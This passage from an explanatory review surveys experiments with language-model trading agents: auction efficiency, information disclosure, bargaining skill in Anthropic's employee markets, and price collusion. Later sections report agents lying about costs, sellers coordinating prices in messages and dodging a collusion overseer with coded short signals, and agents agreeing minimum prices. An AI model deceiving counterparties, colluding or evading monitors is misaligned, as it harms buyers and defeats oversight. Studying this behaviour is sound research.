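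GPT-5.4 would probably have made more trades if it had been given more than 300 turns, since every one-cent step brings the quotes closer. Struski and colleagues accept this, but argue that a market should also work quickly. Until the quotes meet, the gains from trade are unrealised and outsiders can learn little from the price. Extra time would also not help with GPT-5.4 mini's main problem, which was that the wrong agents traded.

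Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, had earlier run the same market with GPT-4 and no fixed cap. Each round ended only after three final calls for quotes had brought no response. The agents made six trades in four of the five rounds and five in the other, much closer to the efficient number than GPT-5.4 came, even though GPT-4 is a far older model. But the open-ended rounds may not explain the difference, because Jia and Yuan also matched quotes differently and did not require each quote to improve on the last.

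Jia and Yuan concluded that language models "lacked the capacity to achieve market equilibrium", because the average price rose from $2.04 to $2.20 and then drifted back to $2.02 without a steady trend. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion implies. They report a "coefficient of convergence" of 4.17 in the first round and 2.67 in the last, which look better than the price dispersion among Smith's students. However, the coefficient appears to be just the average price minus $2.00, in cents, which it matches to within a cent in all five rounds. One trade at $1.50 and another at $2.50 would therefore get a perfect score of zero, although their dispersion on Smith's measure would be 25 per cent.

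Changing the rules might fix slow haggling with fewer resources than adding time would take. If every improvement had to be at least 10 cents, eight steps would close the 75-cent gap. The exchange could also announce how many turns remain. Neither change is sure to work. In simulations by Niu and colleagues, a stricter improvement rule sharply reduced efficiency among programs that learn.

### One quote each, with everything revealed

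In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) removed the haggling. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one quote without seeing anyone else's. The exchange paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two quotes if the bid was at least as high as the ask, and the auction stopped at the first pair that failed this test.

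The study tested ten models in 30 markets, with values and costs between 0 and 100. Each model again traded with copies of itself. The researchers varied only what the agents knew:

- **Least:** each agent knew only its own value or cost.
- **Coarse:** everyone also saw the buyers ranked by value and the sellers ranked by cost, but no figures.
- **Full:** everyone also saw every value and cost.

The exchange rejected any quote that could bring a loss, a sensible precaution judging by the bargaining sessions in the same study. In 270 of these sessions between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the model tried 13 times to accept a price at which it would lose money, and the software blocked every trade. In 11 of those cases, the model had written in its reasoning that it should refuse. One buyer with a value of 41.40 tried to accept a price of 55 straight after working out that the result would be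 negative.

In the auctions, full disclosure reduced the realised gains of nine of the ten models compared with coarse disclosure. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Efficiency with rankings only | Efficiency with all values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

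Gains fell for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, though only slightly for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers collected one set of responses for each market and level of disclosure, so a rerun could change the figures for individual models. The drops for Grok and Opus are probably too large to be explained by variation between runs.

### The right partners at incompatible prices

Erdogan and colleagues also calculated how much surplus each auction would have produced if every worthwhile pair formed by ranking the quotes had traded, whether or not their quotes crossed. This figure stayed above 99 per cent for every model, even with full disclosure. The ranking still paired the right buyers and sellers, but their quotes did not cross.

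The six-trader market (values 10, 8 and 5; costs 2, 4 and 7) shows how this can happen. Suppose every trader can see all six figures. The buyer at 10 realises that the third buyer can't bid more than 5, and so bids 5.10. The buyer at 8 reasons the same way and bids 5.05. The seller at 2 sees that the third seller can't ask less than 7 and asks 6.90, and the seller at 4 asks 6.95. The auction pairs the buyer at 10 with the seller at 2 and the buyer at 8 with the seller at 4, which is the efficient allocation. But neither bid reaches its ask, so nobody trades and efficiency is zero.

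A trader who doesn't know the other traders' values and costs can't tell exactly how far it can push the price and still trade. The buyer with a value of 10 might bid 7 or 8 to be safe. The models' quotes fit this explanation. With full disclosure, sellers asked for prices further above their costs for every model, and buyers bid further below their values for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

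This does not fit well with the usual explanation of missed trades, which is private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof depends on each trader being unsure of the other's value or cost. Full disclosure removes that uncertainty. If everyone in the six-trader market who should trade quoted 6, both trades would go ahead and none of them could do better by quoting something else. But the same would be true if they all quoted 5.50 or all quoted 6.50, so the traders still have to guess one another's quotes, and they get only one attempt.

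The damage should therefore be greatest where many prices are possible, and it was. In markets where the smallest gain from an efficient trade was 35 to 50, full disclosure reduced the number of completed trades for nine of the ten models and made no difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Where that gain was 2 to 8, several models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed more trades with full disclosure. If a seller's cost is 48 and a buyer's value is 52, both can tell from the exact figures where to quote, and they have only a narrow range of prices to bargain over.

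Copies of one model might guess one another's quotes unusually well or unusually badly, so Erdogan and colleagues also tested six pairings of different models, with one model playing the buyers and the other the sellers. Full disclosure reduced efficiency in all six, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Some of these pairings included Gemini 3.7 Flash, so its resistance to the problem did not carry over to markets it shared with other models.

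### Are the models worse than random traders?

Gode and Sunder's random traders reached an efficiency of about 99 per cent, and some language models may trade worse than chance in a continuous auction with short rounds. If the seller with a cost of $1.00 who faced a bid of $2.25 had drawn a random ask between $1.00 and $4.00, it would have crossed the spread 42 per cent of the time. Random traders trade quickly because they don't hold out for a better price. A profit-seeker who improves its offer by a cent at a time cannot cross until the gap has almost closed.

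Random traders lose this advantage in a one-shot auction because they can't try again. If the six traders each quoted once at random under the no-loss rule, with a price cap of 12, the highest bid would be below the lowest ask 44 per cent of the time, and nobody would trade. Average efficiency therefore could not exceed 56 per cent. Erdogan and colleagues used different markets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 62 per cent may not be worse than chance under those rules.

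Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, put both kinds of trader under the same rules. They simulated ten households buying electricity and ten selling spare solar power in a call auction held once a day for 100 days. Buyers could always buy from the grid at 20 cents a unit, and sellers could always sell to it at 10. The random traders drew their quotes from between these two prices, so they could not lose by trading. If all the households trade equal amounts, random traders should complete half of the possible trades on average, because each quote is equally likely to rank in the upper or lower half of the 20 quotes.

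Traders running on GPT-5 mini completed more trades than random traders from the first day. They knew both grid prices, which amounts to full disclosure, and GPT-5 mini was one of the nine models that did worse with full disclosure in the one-shot auctions. Yet the number of trades stayed high. The solar market may have been easier because every pair of traders had the same two limits, with an obvious midpoint at 15 cents. The price still climbed from about 14 cents to 18 as sellers found that buyers would keep paying more.

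Lotfi and colleagues mixed the types of trader and raised both grid prices by 7 cents. A simple learning program then did worse than the random traders because it kept quoting the prices that had worked before, while the language models adjusted at once. Whether trading skill beats random quoting therefore depends on the rules, the time available and how far conditions have changed.

None of these results isolates the effect of a model's capability, and they are mixed on whether stronger models make worse markets. GPT-5.4 mini beat GPT-5.4 in Smith's market, and Opus 5.5 lost far more from full disclosure than Sonnet 5 did, but with rankings only, Opus did slightly better than Sonnet. The models differ in training as well as size, and Erdogan and colleagues ran all of theirs with low reasoning effort. The smaller model's success surprised Struski and colleagues, who say that explaining it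 would take an experiment designed to compare models of different sizes.

### Choosing what agents may see

The effect of disclosure on people is also mixed. Kimbrough and Smyth describe four early sessions, run by Smith, in which traders knew every value and cost. Prices in these sessions no longer converged reliably. At the competitive price, one side would have earned almost all the gains from trade. Smith thought sellers who could see this held out for more, and buyers gave in out of fairness or fear of missing a trade. Kimbrough and Smyth's own sessions converged despite full disclosure when nobody had market power, but their traders could keep revising their quotes and learn from one period to the next.

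*The Role of Information in a Continuous Double Auction* (Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment closer to the one-shot design. Five buyers and five sellers each chose one quote per round, and software entered the quotes into an order book in random order. Some groups saw only the average price from the previous round, while others saw every quote. The extra information reduced efficiency in the first five rounds but made no clear difference in the next 15. Efficiency levelled off at about 80 per cent in both kinds of group, with too few trades. People who can quote only once per round miss trades too, and they seem to need practice before they can handle more information, whereas the models in the one-shot auctions got no practice.

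Disclosure is thus a market rule like any other, and an exchange for AI agents would have to decide what to disclose. Publishing values reveals more than publishing quotes. If a buyer with a value of 10 bids 7, sellers who see the bid know they can get 7 now, because the buyer has to honour it, but sellers who also see the value know how much further they could push. An exchange normally doesn't know traders' values, so it can't reveal them. That would change if owners registered limits with it so that it could stop their agents from trading at a loss. The exchange would then hold the same information whose disclosure did so much damage in these auctions, and it would have to keep it from the other agents. If only one side saw it, that side would probably take a larger share, as happened with all four models that Erdogan and colleagues tested this way.

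Keeping agents' values secret also has drawbacks. When two agents had ten kinds of goods to swap rather than one good to price, all ten models proposed better exchanges if the agents knew each other's exact values, and nearly all achieved larger gains. Without that information, it is difficult to find mutually beneficial swaps among so many possible ones. In a double auction for a single good, the ranking of quotes already shows which trades would benefit both sides.

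Agents also respond to information that contains nothing about values or costs. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, put small Llama, Qwen and Mistral language models into a simulated share market and changed only the wording of company news. When a layoff announcement included an explanation as well as the facts, Mistral's agents took 75 per cent of their opportunities to trade instead of 14, while the other two models traded less. In a second experiment, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts made all three models trade less on average. The shares had no known true value, so the study can't show whether efficiency rose or fell. But even if an exchange carefully controlled what it published, its agents' willingness to trade would still depend on how companies and journalists phrase the news.

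## Who gets the gains when traders differ in skill

A language model that trades only with copies of itself may waste surplus, but it never faces a more skilled trader. When traders differ in skill, a market can be fully efficient and still leave some people with almost none of the gains.

Suppose the right pairs trade in the six-trader market (values 10, 8 and 5; costs 2, 4 and 7), but the sellers are far better at haggling. The buyer at 10 pays 9.90 to the seller at 2, and the buyer at 8 pays 7.90 to the seller at 4. The sellers gain 11.80 in total and the buyers 0.20.

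Gode and Sunder used a separate measure for this, called profit dispersion. It compares each trader's actual profit, *a*, with the profit *e* that the trader would have made if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price. With *n* traders, it is

√[ Σ(*a* − *e*)² / *n* ]

At an equilibrium price of 6, the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 would each earn 4, the buyer at 8 and the seller at 4 would each earn 2, and the other two would earn nothing.

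| Prices paid by the buyers at 10 and 8 | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain | Efficiency | Profit dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.90 and 7.90 | 0.20 | 11.80 | 100% | 2.50 |
| 2.10 and 4.10 | 11.80 | 0.20 | 100% | 2.50 |
| 7 and 7 | 4 | 8 | 100% | 0.82 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0 |

In the 1993 experiments, people's profits were closest to equilibrium, followed by those of ZI-C traders, which quote at random but never at a loss, and then those of ZI-U traders. ZI-C traders matched people on efficiency but not on how the gains were divided. In the six-trader market, a random buyer who values the good at 10 might pay the seller whose cost is 2 anything from 2 to 10, and profit dispersion is typically about 1.5 even if the right pairs trade.

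For random traders, though, these differences in profit are luck, and in this market they average out over many periods. A bad haggler gets a worse price every time, so the losses add up. Either luck or skill could explain the spread of profits in a single period, so showing that skill is the cause requires repeated trades, or the same trade with different traders.

### Programs against people

Cliff (2022), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, credits a 2001 study by Rajarshi Das and colleagues at IBM with first showing that programs could beat human traders. The researchers put people and programs into the same continuous double auction. Some programs used a version of ZIP, and others used a version of GD, which also learns from past quotes.

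In the mixed markets, the programs consistently earned more than the people. This surprised the researchers, because each group had come close to full efficiency when trading among themselves. Prices in the mixed markets also stayed away from equilibrium, although they had converged in the separate ones. But high efficiency within each group is weak evidence of what happens when the groups trade with each other. Once every worthwhile trade takes place, the total surplus is fixed, so anything extra the programs earn comes out of the people's share.

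Which program is best depends on the competition. Cliff explains that experts long considered a learning program called AA the best publicly known strategy, until simulations showed that two very simple programs could sometimes beat it. One of them, SHVR, always improves on the best quote by the smallest permitted step. The other, GVWY (short for "giveaway"), quotes its own limit. A GVWY buyer with a limit of 10 bids 10, but if the best ask is 6.50, it pays only 6.50 and keeps the difference. It gives up its whole gain only if its bid arrives first and a seller then accepts it.

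More recently, *PieArena* (2026) tested language models on business-school negotiation cases and found that the best performed at the level of MBA students. The human comparison came from 167 sessions between people at an elite business school. These were negotiations rather than double auctions. As more people use agents, differences between agents may come to matter more than the difference between agents and people.

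### A stronger agent and a weaker one

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a market in which its Claude models traded on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100 (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

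Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, including the one whose trades were honored, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The mean price was $20.05 and the median $12. If the two effects add together, an item would cost $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, about a quarter of the mean price. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller, although the owner and the buyer were the same both times.

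These estimates cover only completed deals, and the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better, which would make the price effect look larger than it was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Some of those deals may have added to the total surplus, and others may have come at the expense of people with Haiku.

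The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 while those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from all four versions. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

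The rankings are weak evidence that nobody could tell the difference. If 60 per cent of all users preferred Opus, a sample of 28 would often produce rankings like these. People were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone who got a better snowboard might not mind paying a few dollars more. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence. In ordinary use the disadvantage would be even less visible, because people would see one deal instead of four.

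*The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports a smaller gap. In retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. The $2.45 gap in Project Deal is about 12 per cent of the mean price. Much of the difference may be because new goods usually have a list price that limits haggling, while used goods such as a ten-year-old folding bike do not.

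### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some employees in Project Deal wanted their agents to be friendly, and others told them to start low and negotiate hard. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, what sellers received or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, possibly because they had better things to sell. The higher asking prices accounted for almost all of the $6 difference.

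The comparison between models and instructions is not quite fair, because Anthropic assigned the models at random while people chose their own instructions. Other research has found that prompts matter. In a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), people wrote and refined prompts for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to do better overall, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. A tested and refined prompt probably has more effect than a request to "negotiate hard" in a ten-minute interview.

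Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a second employee market, gives better evidence on this question. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and their agents tried to trade it for one they would enjoy. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

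One likely reason is that a short instruction covers few of the decisions that affect a deal. In Project Deal, an Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent selling the same ruby asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Both agents had the same owner and instructions, but they set different opening prices and responded differently to buyers' interest. An owner could specify these choices in advance, but an owner who knew how to do that would have little need for a skilled agent.

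### What an agent doesn't know about its owner

Project Swap also measured how well each agent understood the person it represented. After a chat of about five minutes, the agent ranked ten books by how much it thought its owner would like them, and the owner ranked the same ten. Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents put the owner's preferred book first in 61 per cent of them, or about 27, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

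An agent choosing between two books still picks the wrong one about four times in ten, though Anthropic calls this accuracy surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Suppose two people would each prefer the other's book. If each agent has a 61 per cent chance of recognising this, and their mistakes are independent, both will agree to the swap only 37 per cent of the time. If both people would prefer to keep their own books, the agents will still agree to swap 15 per cent of the time. A no-loss rule based on the agents' own estimates would not stop those swaps, because each agent expects its owner to gain.

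This fits what Anthropic found in the Project Deal market. The agents traded well, and the results fell short mainly because of what the agents didn't know about their owners. One agent bought its owner exactly the same snowboard the owner already had.

In both employee markets, agents found their own partners and negotiated their own terms, with no central order book to match the highest bid with the lowest ask. The results therefore show how much skill can matter when agents have to haggle, but not how large the gaps would be in a double auction.

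### The advantage of the first offer

Gains can also be very unequal when both traders are equally skilled. Erdogan and colleagues had two copies of the same model bargain over one item, and the copy that made the first offer often took most of the surplus. The agents took turns proposing prices, with a limit of two, four or six messages in total. The last message could only accept or reject, so when the limit was two, the first agent made a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

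Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80. A seller who knows both figures can ask 79, and a buyer who wants as much profit as possible should accept, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's value would run a big risk of losing the sale by asking 79.

GPT-5.1 behaved much like this. With two messages, its sellers took 69 per cent of the surplus in completed deals when they moved first and knew only that some price would benefit both sides. Their share rose to 97 per cent when both agents knew the exact value and cost. When the buyer moved first, the same information cut the sellers' share from 27 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

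Allowing more offers usually made the split more even. With six messages and full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers took 75 per cent of the surplus when they moved first and 33 per cent when they moved second. Other models became more even-handed. The researchers scored each deal by multiplying the buyer's share of the surplus by the seller's share and then by four, so an equal split scores 1 and a 90 to 10 split scores 0.36. With full disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5's completed deals averaged 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 hardly changed its approach. Even with six messages, its sellers took 99 per cent when they moved first and 17 per cent when they moved second.

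Full disclosure made Grok more likely to reach a deal. With six messages, its agents agreed 80 per cent of the time when they knew only that a profitable price existed, and every time when they knew the exact figures. They realised more of the surplus, but one side took nearly all of it, and the average score of the deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. In the one-shot auctions, where traders could not respond to each other's quotes, full disclosure had mostly reduced efficiency.

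Knowing the other side's limit was much less useful to an agent that moved second. In the two-message version, giving only the seller the exact figures raised sellers' gains for all ten models when the seller moved first. When the buyer moved first, the seller could only accept or refuse, not ask for more, and having the figures left sellers' gains unchanged or lower for nine of the ten.

The rules also allowed the agents to make false claims about their costs. In one session, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.40 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below cost, although the seller had noted in its written reasoning that the offer would give it a profit of 2.60. The buyer concluded that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller refused that too, so neither gained anything.

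### Pricing rules for poor hagglers

A call auction that sets one uniform price for every trade can protect a poor haggler from much of this. Suppose the buyer at 10 naively bids 10, the buyer at 8 bids 6.10, and the sellers at 2 and 4 ask 5.80 and 5.90. The other two traders quote their true limits. Under the rule Erdogan and colleagues used, each pair trades at the midpoint of its own quotes, so the naive buyer pays 7.90 and the buyer at 8 pays 6. In a continuous double auction, the naive buyer would pay less than 6 if the sellers had quoted first, but 10 if the bid was already in the book when a seller arrived. With a uniform price set in the middle of the range where bids and asks balance, every trade would take place at 6.

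The protection is weaker if everybody on one side is a poor haggler. Suppose all three buyers bid their true values, while the sellers at 2 and 4 ask 6.90 and 6.95. The uniform price is then about 6.98, and the buyers keep about 4 of the surplus of 12. That is still twice what they would keep if each pair traded at its own midpoint, because the seller at 7, who sells nothing, would compete at any price above 7. A uniform price therefore depends on competition to keep it within reasonable limits, and with only one buyer and one seller it is simply the price they agree on.

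An exchange can set one price only for goods that are similar enough to share it. It could do so for a hundred identical phones, but not for a snowboard, a ruby and a broken bike. For one-off goods, letting several buyers bid openly would help an inexperienced seller, as it helped the owner of the ruby, but would do little for an inexperienced buyer. Allowing counter-offers reduces the first mover's advantage with most models, though not with Grok 4.7. Choosing at random who goes first would even out the advantage over many deals, but would not make any single deal more equal.

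Spending limits can keep an agent within its owner's budget, but they don't make up for weak bargaining. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and whose agent negotiated a discount and agreed to pay $900. A $500 limit would have blocked the purchase. But if the owner had been willing to pay up to $1,000, a limit set at that amount would have let the agent pay $900 even if a better agent could have got the phone for $700.

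Giving everyone the same model would remove the difference in quality between agents, but some agents would still have the advantage of moving first, and agents would still not know their owners' preferences. An agent cannot learn from a pricing rule which book its owner would rather read. It could ask before closing the deal, but the agents in Project Deal never did.

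## Collusion, monitoring and sanctions

Competition protects a trader who bargains badly only if the traders on the other side compete with each other. In the six-trader market (buyers' values 10, 8 and 5; sellers' costs 2, 4 and 7), the seller whose cost is 7 normally sells nothing, but stops the other two from charging much more than 7. If all three sellers agree to charge 7.90, the buyers lose that protection. This is collusion, or tacit collusion if the sellers keep prices up without an explicit agreement. Experiments with people suggest that a double auction makes such agreements hard to keep. Posted prices make them easier, and language models can settle on high posted prices even when they cannot communicate.

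### Why sellers break their agreements

At 7.90 the buyers at 10 and 8 still want a unit each, but all three sellers can now make a profit, so one seller will be left without a buyer. Suppose the buyer at 10 pays 7.90 to the seller at 2. That leaves one buyer and two sellers. If the buyer at 8 bids 7.20, the seller at 4 can gain 3.20 by accepting and the seller at 7 can gain 0.20. A seller who keeps the promise will probably sell nothing, and each knows the other has seen the bid.

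The two cheaper sellers could afford to pay the third to stay out of the market. Together they would gain 9.80 at a price of 7.90, compared with 6 at a price of 6, while the third seller, whose cost is 7, could earn at most 0.90 by selling. But they would need a way to make the payment and a reason to trust one another.

In a continuous double auction, colluding sellers have to resist the temptation to undercut the agreed price throughout the session. Any of them can sell a single unit below that price at any moment, and rivals who notice cannot undo the sale. Buyers can also tempt sellers by bidding just below the agreed price.

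When sellers post prices, each sets one price for the whole trading period before seeing what the others have posted. A seller who loses customers cannot respond until the next period. Wellford points out that sellers can still signal to one another through the prices they post, whereas buyers cannot learn from each other's refusals to pay, because those are private.

### Four minutes between trading periods

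Isaac and Plott (1981), in *The Opportunity for Conspiracy in Restraint of Trade*, tested double auctions in which traders could conspire. Competitive theory predicted the results better than cartel theories did, but attempts to conspire still made these markets measurably different from ones where nobody could conspire.

In 1984 experimenters compared double auctions directly with posted prices. They linked four sellers in Arizona by computer to four buyers in Indiana. Between trading periods the sellers left their terminals and talked for four minutes. They could discuss prices, but not their individual costs or payments to one another. The buyers did not know about the meetings.

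In three of the four double auctions, prices were above the competitive range but well below what a monopolist would charge. Results in the six posted-price markets varied more. One group of sellers reached the monopoly price, four ended between the monopoly and competitive levels, and one conspired to fix the price at the competitive level. The most successful group took turns posting a price so high that nobody would buy, which let the other three sell at the monopoly price.

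Overall, the conspirators' prices were higher with posted prices than in the double auctions, and statistically indistinguishable from a single seller's. However, single sellers in these experiments usually fell well short of the monopoly profit. Ten sessions is a small sample, but the difference between the two types of market fits the experimenters' explanation that a price fixed for the whole period gives conspirators less chance to cheat.

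However, posted prices do not guarantee collusion. Wellford describes a session in which the experimenters recruited sellers who had tended to collude tacitly in earlier markets. This time the sellers could not talk. Some posted high prices early to encourage the others to follow, but they gave up, and prices settled at the competitive level.

### Language models that could message one another

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, gave language models a similar opportunity. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers had a cost of $80 per lot. Every trader could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds, so at most 150 trades were possible. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played all ten traders, each instructed to make as much profit as possible for its company.

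Sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to fix prices. For comparison, the researchers ran sessions without messages. They also tried adding an overseer who read the messages, a warning from the boss, or both.

Agrawal and colleagues report prices and profits but not the number of trades. However, a seller's profit on each lot is the price minus 80, so dividing total profit by this margin gives a rough estimate. (The profit figures must cover all five sellers together, because one of them exceeds the $600 that a single seller could earn at most.)

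| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades, out of 150 | Estimated gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 | $980 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 | $410 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 | $800 |
| Messages and boss | $96.26 | $378 | 23 | $90 |
| Messages, overseer and boss | $96.16 | $450 | 28 | $110 |

Every trade produces a surplus of $20, so efficiency is the share of the 150 possible trades that took place. It was roughly 53 per cent without messages and 29 per cent with them. These figures are estimates because the published prices are averages per round, not per trade.

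Sellers who could send messages charged more but earned less in total. The ranges of uncertainty overlap for both price and profit, so neither difference is certain. If these sellers were running a cartel, it was ineffective. Every buyer would have gained from paying $99, so a cartel could have sold all 150 lots at that price and earned $2,850 without restricting sales. The sellers did turn more of their high asking prices into profit towards the end, and a longer session might have suited them better.

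The messages provide clearer evidence of collusion than the profits do. In the first round of one session, a seller urged the others to "hold firm on higher asks for now". Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each seller's private reasoning for signs of coordination, and the scores were significantly higher when sellers could send messages.

The boss's warning had by far the largest effect on price. The boss told the sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would "decommission" them if their margins were too low. An agent that believed this would have good reason to refuse cheap deals whatever the other sellers did. The boss did not mention the number of trades, so a seller could best meet the target by making one sale at $99 and then stopping. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may not have colluded and may only have become reluctant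 to lower their prices.

The overseer reduced the average price to slightly below the level in sessions without messages. It scored the sellers' messages for collusion, and if it gave the highest score, sellers were limited to five characters per message for the rest of the session. Some then sent "wait", "~" to suggest holding prices steady, or an arrow pointing down. Before any restriction, one seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". The overseer made almost no difference to the price when the boss's warning was also present.

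The choice of model also affected prices. In a separate set of sessions, the average price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers and $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which compromised more readily. A mixed group of sellers averaged $89.37 and earned the most in total, apparently because it made more sales than either single-model group.

### What counts as too high a price

Agrawal and colleagues count a price as too high if it is above $90, the midpoint between cost and value. But with five buyers and five sellers who each want to trade one lot, supply equals demand at every price between $80 and $100, so $96 is as much a competitive equilibrium price as $90. A price above $90 shows that sellers got more than half of the gains from trade, but hard bargaining could produce that without collusion. If the market had included a sixth seller, the competitive price would have been $80, and a price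 of $96 would have been much stronger evidence of collusion.

Struski and colleagues object more broadly that treating high prices as a sign of collusion assumes sellers would otherwise have reached the competitive price. In their market, GPT-5.4 mini's average price stayed above equilibrium even though the traders could not communicate. Agrawal and colleagues also treat one-cent reductions in an asking price as a possible signal of willingness to cooperate. The one-cent steps in the Struski market suggest a simpler motive, which is to get to the front of the queue while giving up as little money as possible.

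This objection seriously weakens any claim based on the price alone. It is less of a problem for a comparison between sessions with and without messages, because the same model with the same bargaining habits played in both. Messages seem to have raised prices by about $3, but the estimate is uncertain because there were ten sessions in each condition.

Agrawal and colleagues call their market a continuous double auction, but it matched quotes only at the end of each round, as a call auction does, so a seller could not break an agreement mid-round by accepting a tempting bid. This removed one of the features that seem to protect a double auction from collusion. A truly continuous version might therefore be harder for the same models to rig.

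### Pricing programs that never spoke

Most research on collusion between programs has used posted prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a program that learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs had no way to communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and then both returned to the higher price. Economists have since disagreed about how much of this behaviour is real coordination and how much results from programs that stop experimenting too soon.

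Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations with only one local competitor. Margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer then put GPT-4 agents into the Calvano market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they wanted to know whether language models would reach high prices without being told to collude. The agents quickly did so. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and their written plans included concerns about starting a price war.

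More recent models behave similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents all paid the same wholesale price. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

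The agreed minimum prices are plainly collusion. The price matching is harder to interpret, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed as hard as possible. The markup over wholesale cost would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic reports neither the markup nor the number of runs.

### Mixing models from different companies

Copies of one model might find it easy to coordinate because they reason similarly. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether mixing models would prevent this. The study used small models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Four sellers each posted one price per period for 200 periods. They saw all the prices from the previous 20 periods but could not communicate, and they were told only to maximize long-run profit.

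Each unit cost 1 to supply. Without collusion, theory predicts a price of 1.33, at which no seller can gain by changing only its own price. If the four sellers acted as a monopolist, they would charge 2.05. Lee's collusion index is 0 when sellers earn the profit expected at 1.33 and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. Each row of the table averages 20 runs.

| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs in which prices settled |
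|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Gemini and Claude together came closer to the monopoly profit than either did alone, while the market with one seller using each model was close to competitive on average. None of the effects of mixing was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ordering of the markets matters more than the size of the effects. A regulator could not rely on sellers' use of software from different companies to prevent collusion.

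Gemini sellers led prices up, but DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and tended to settle at the highest prices, while their rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. A law that punished whoever led the price up would therefore often miss the sellers who profited most.

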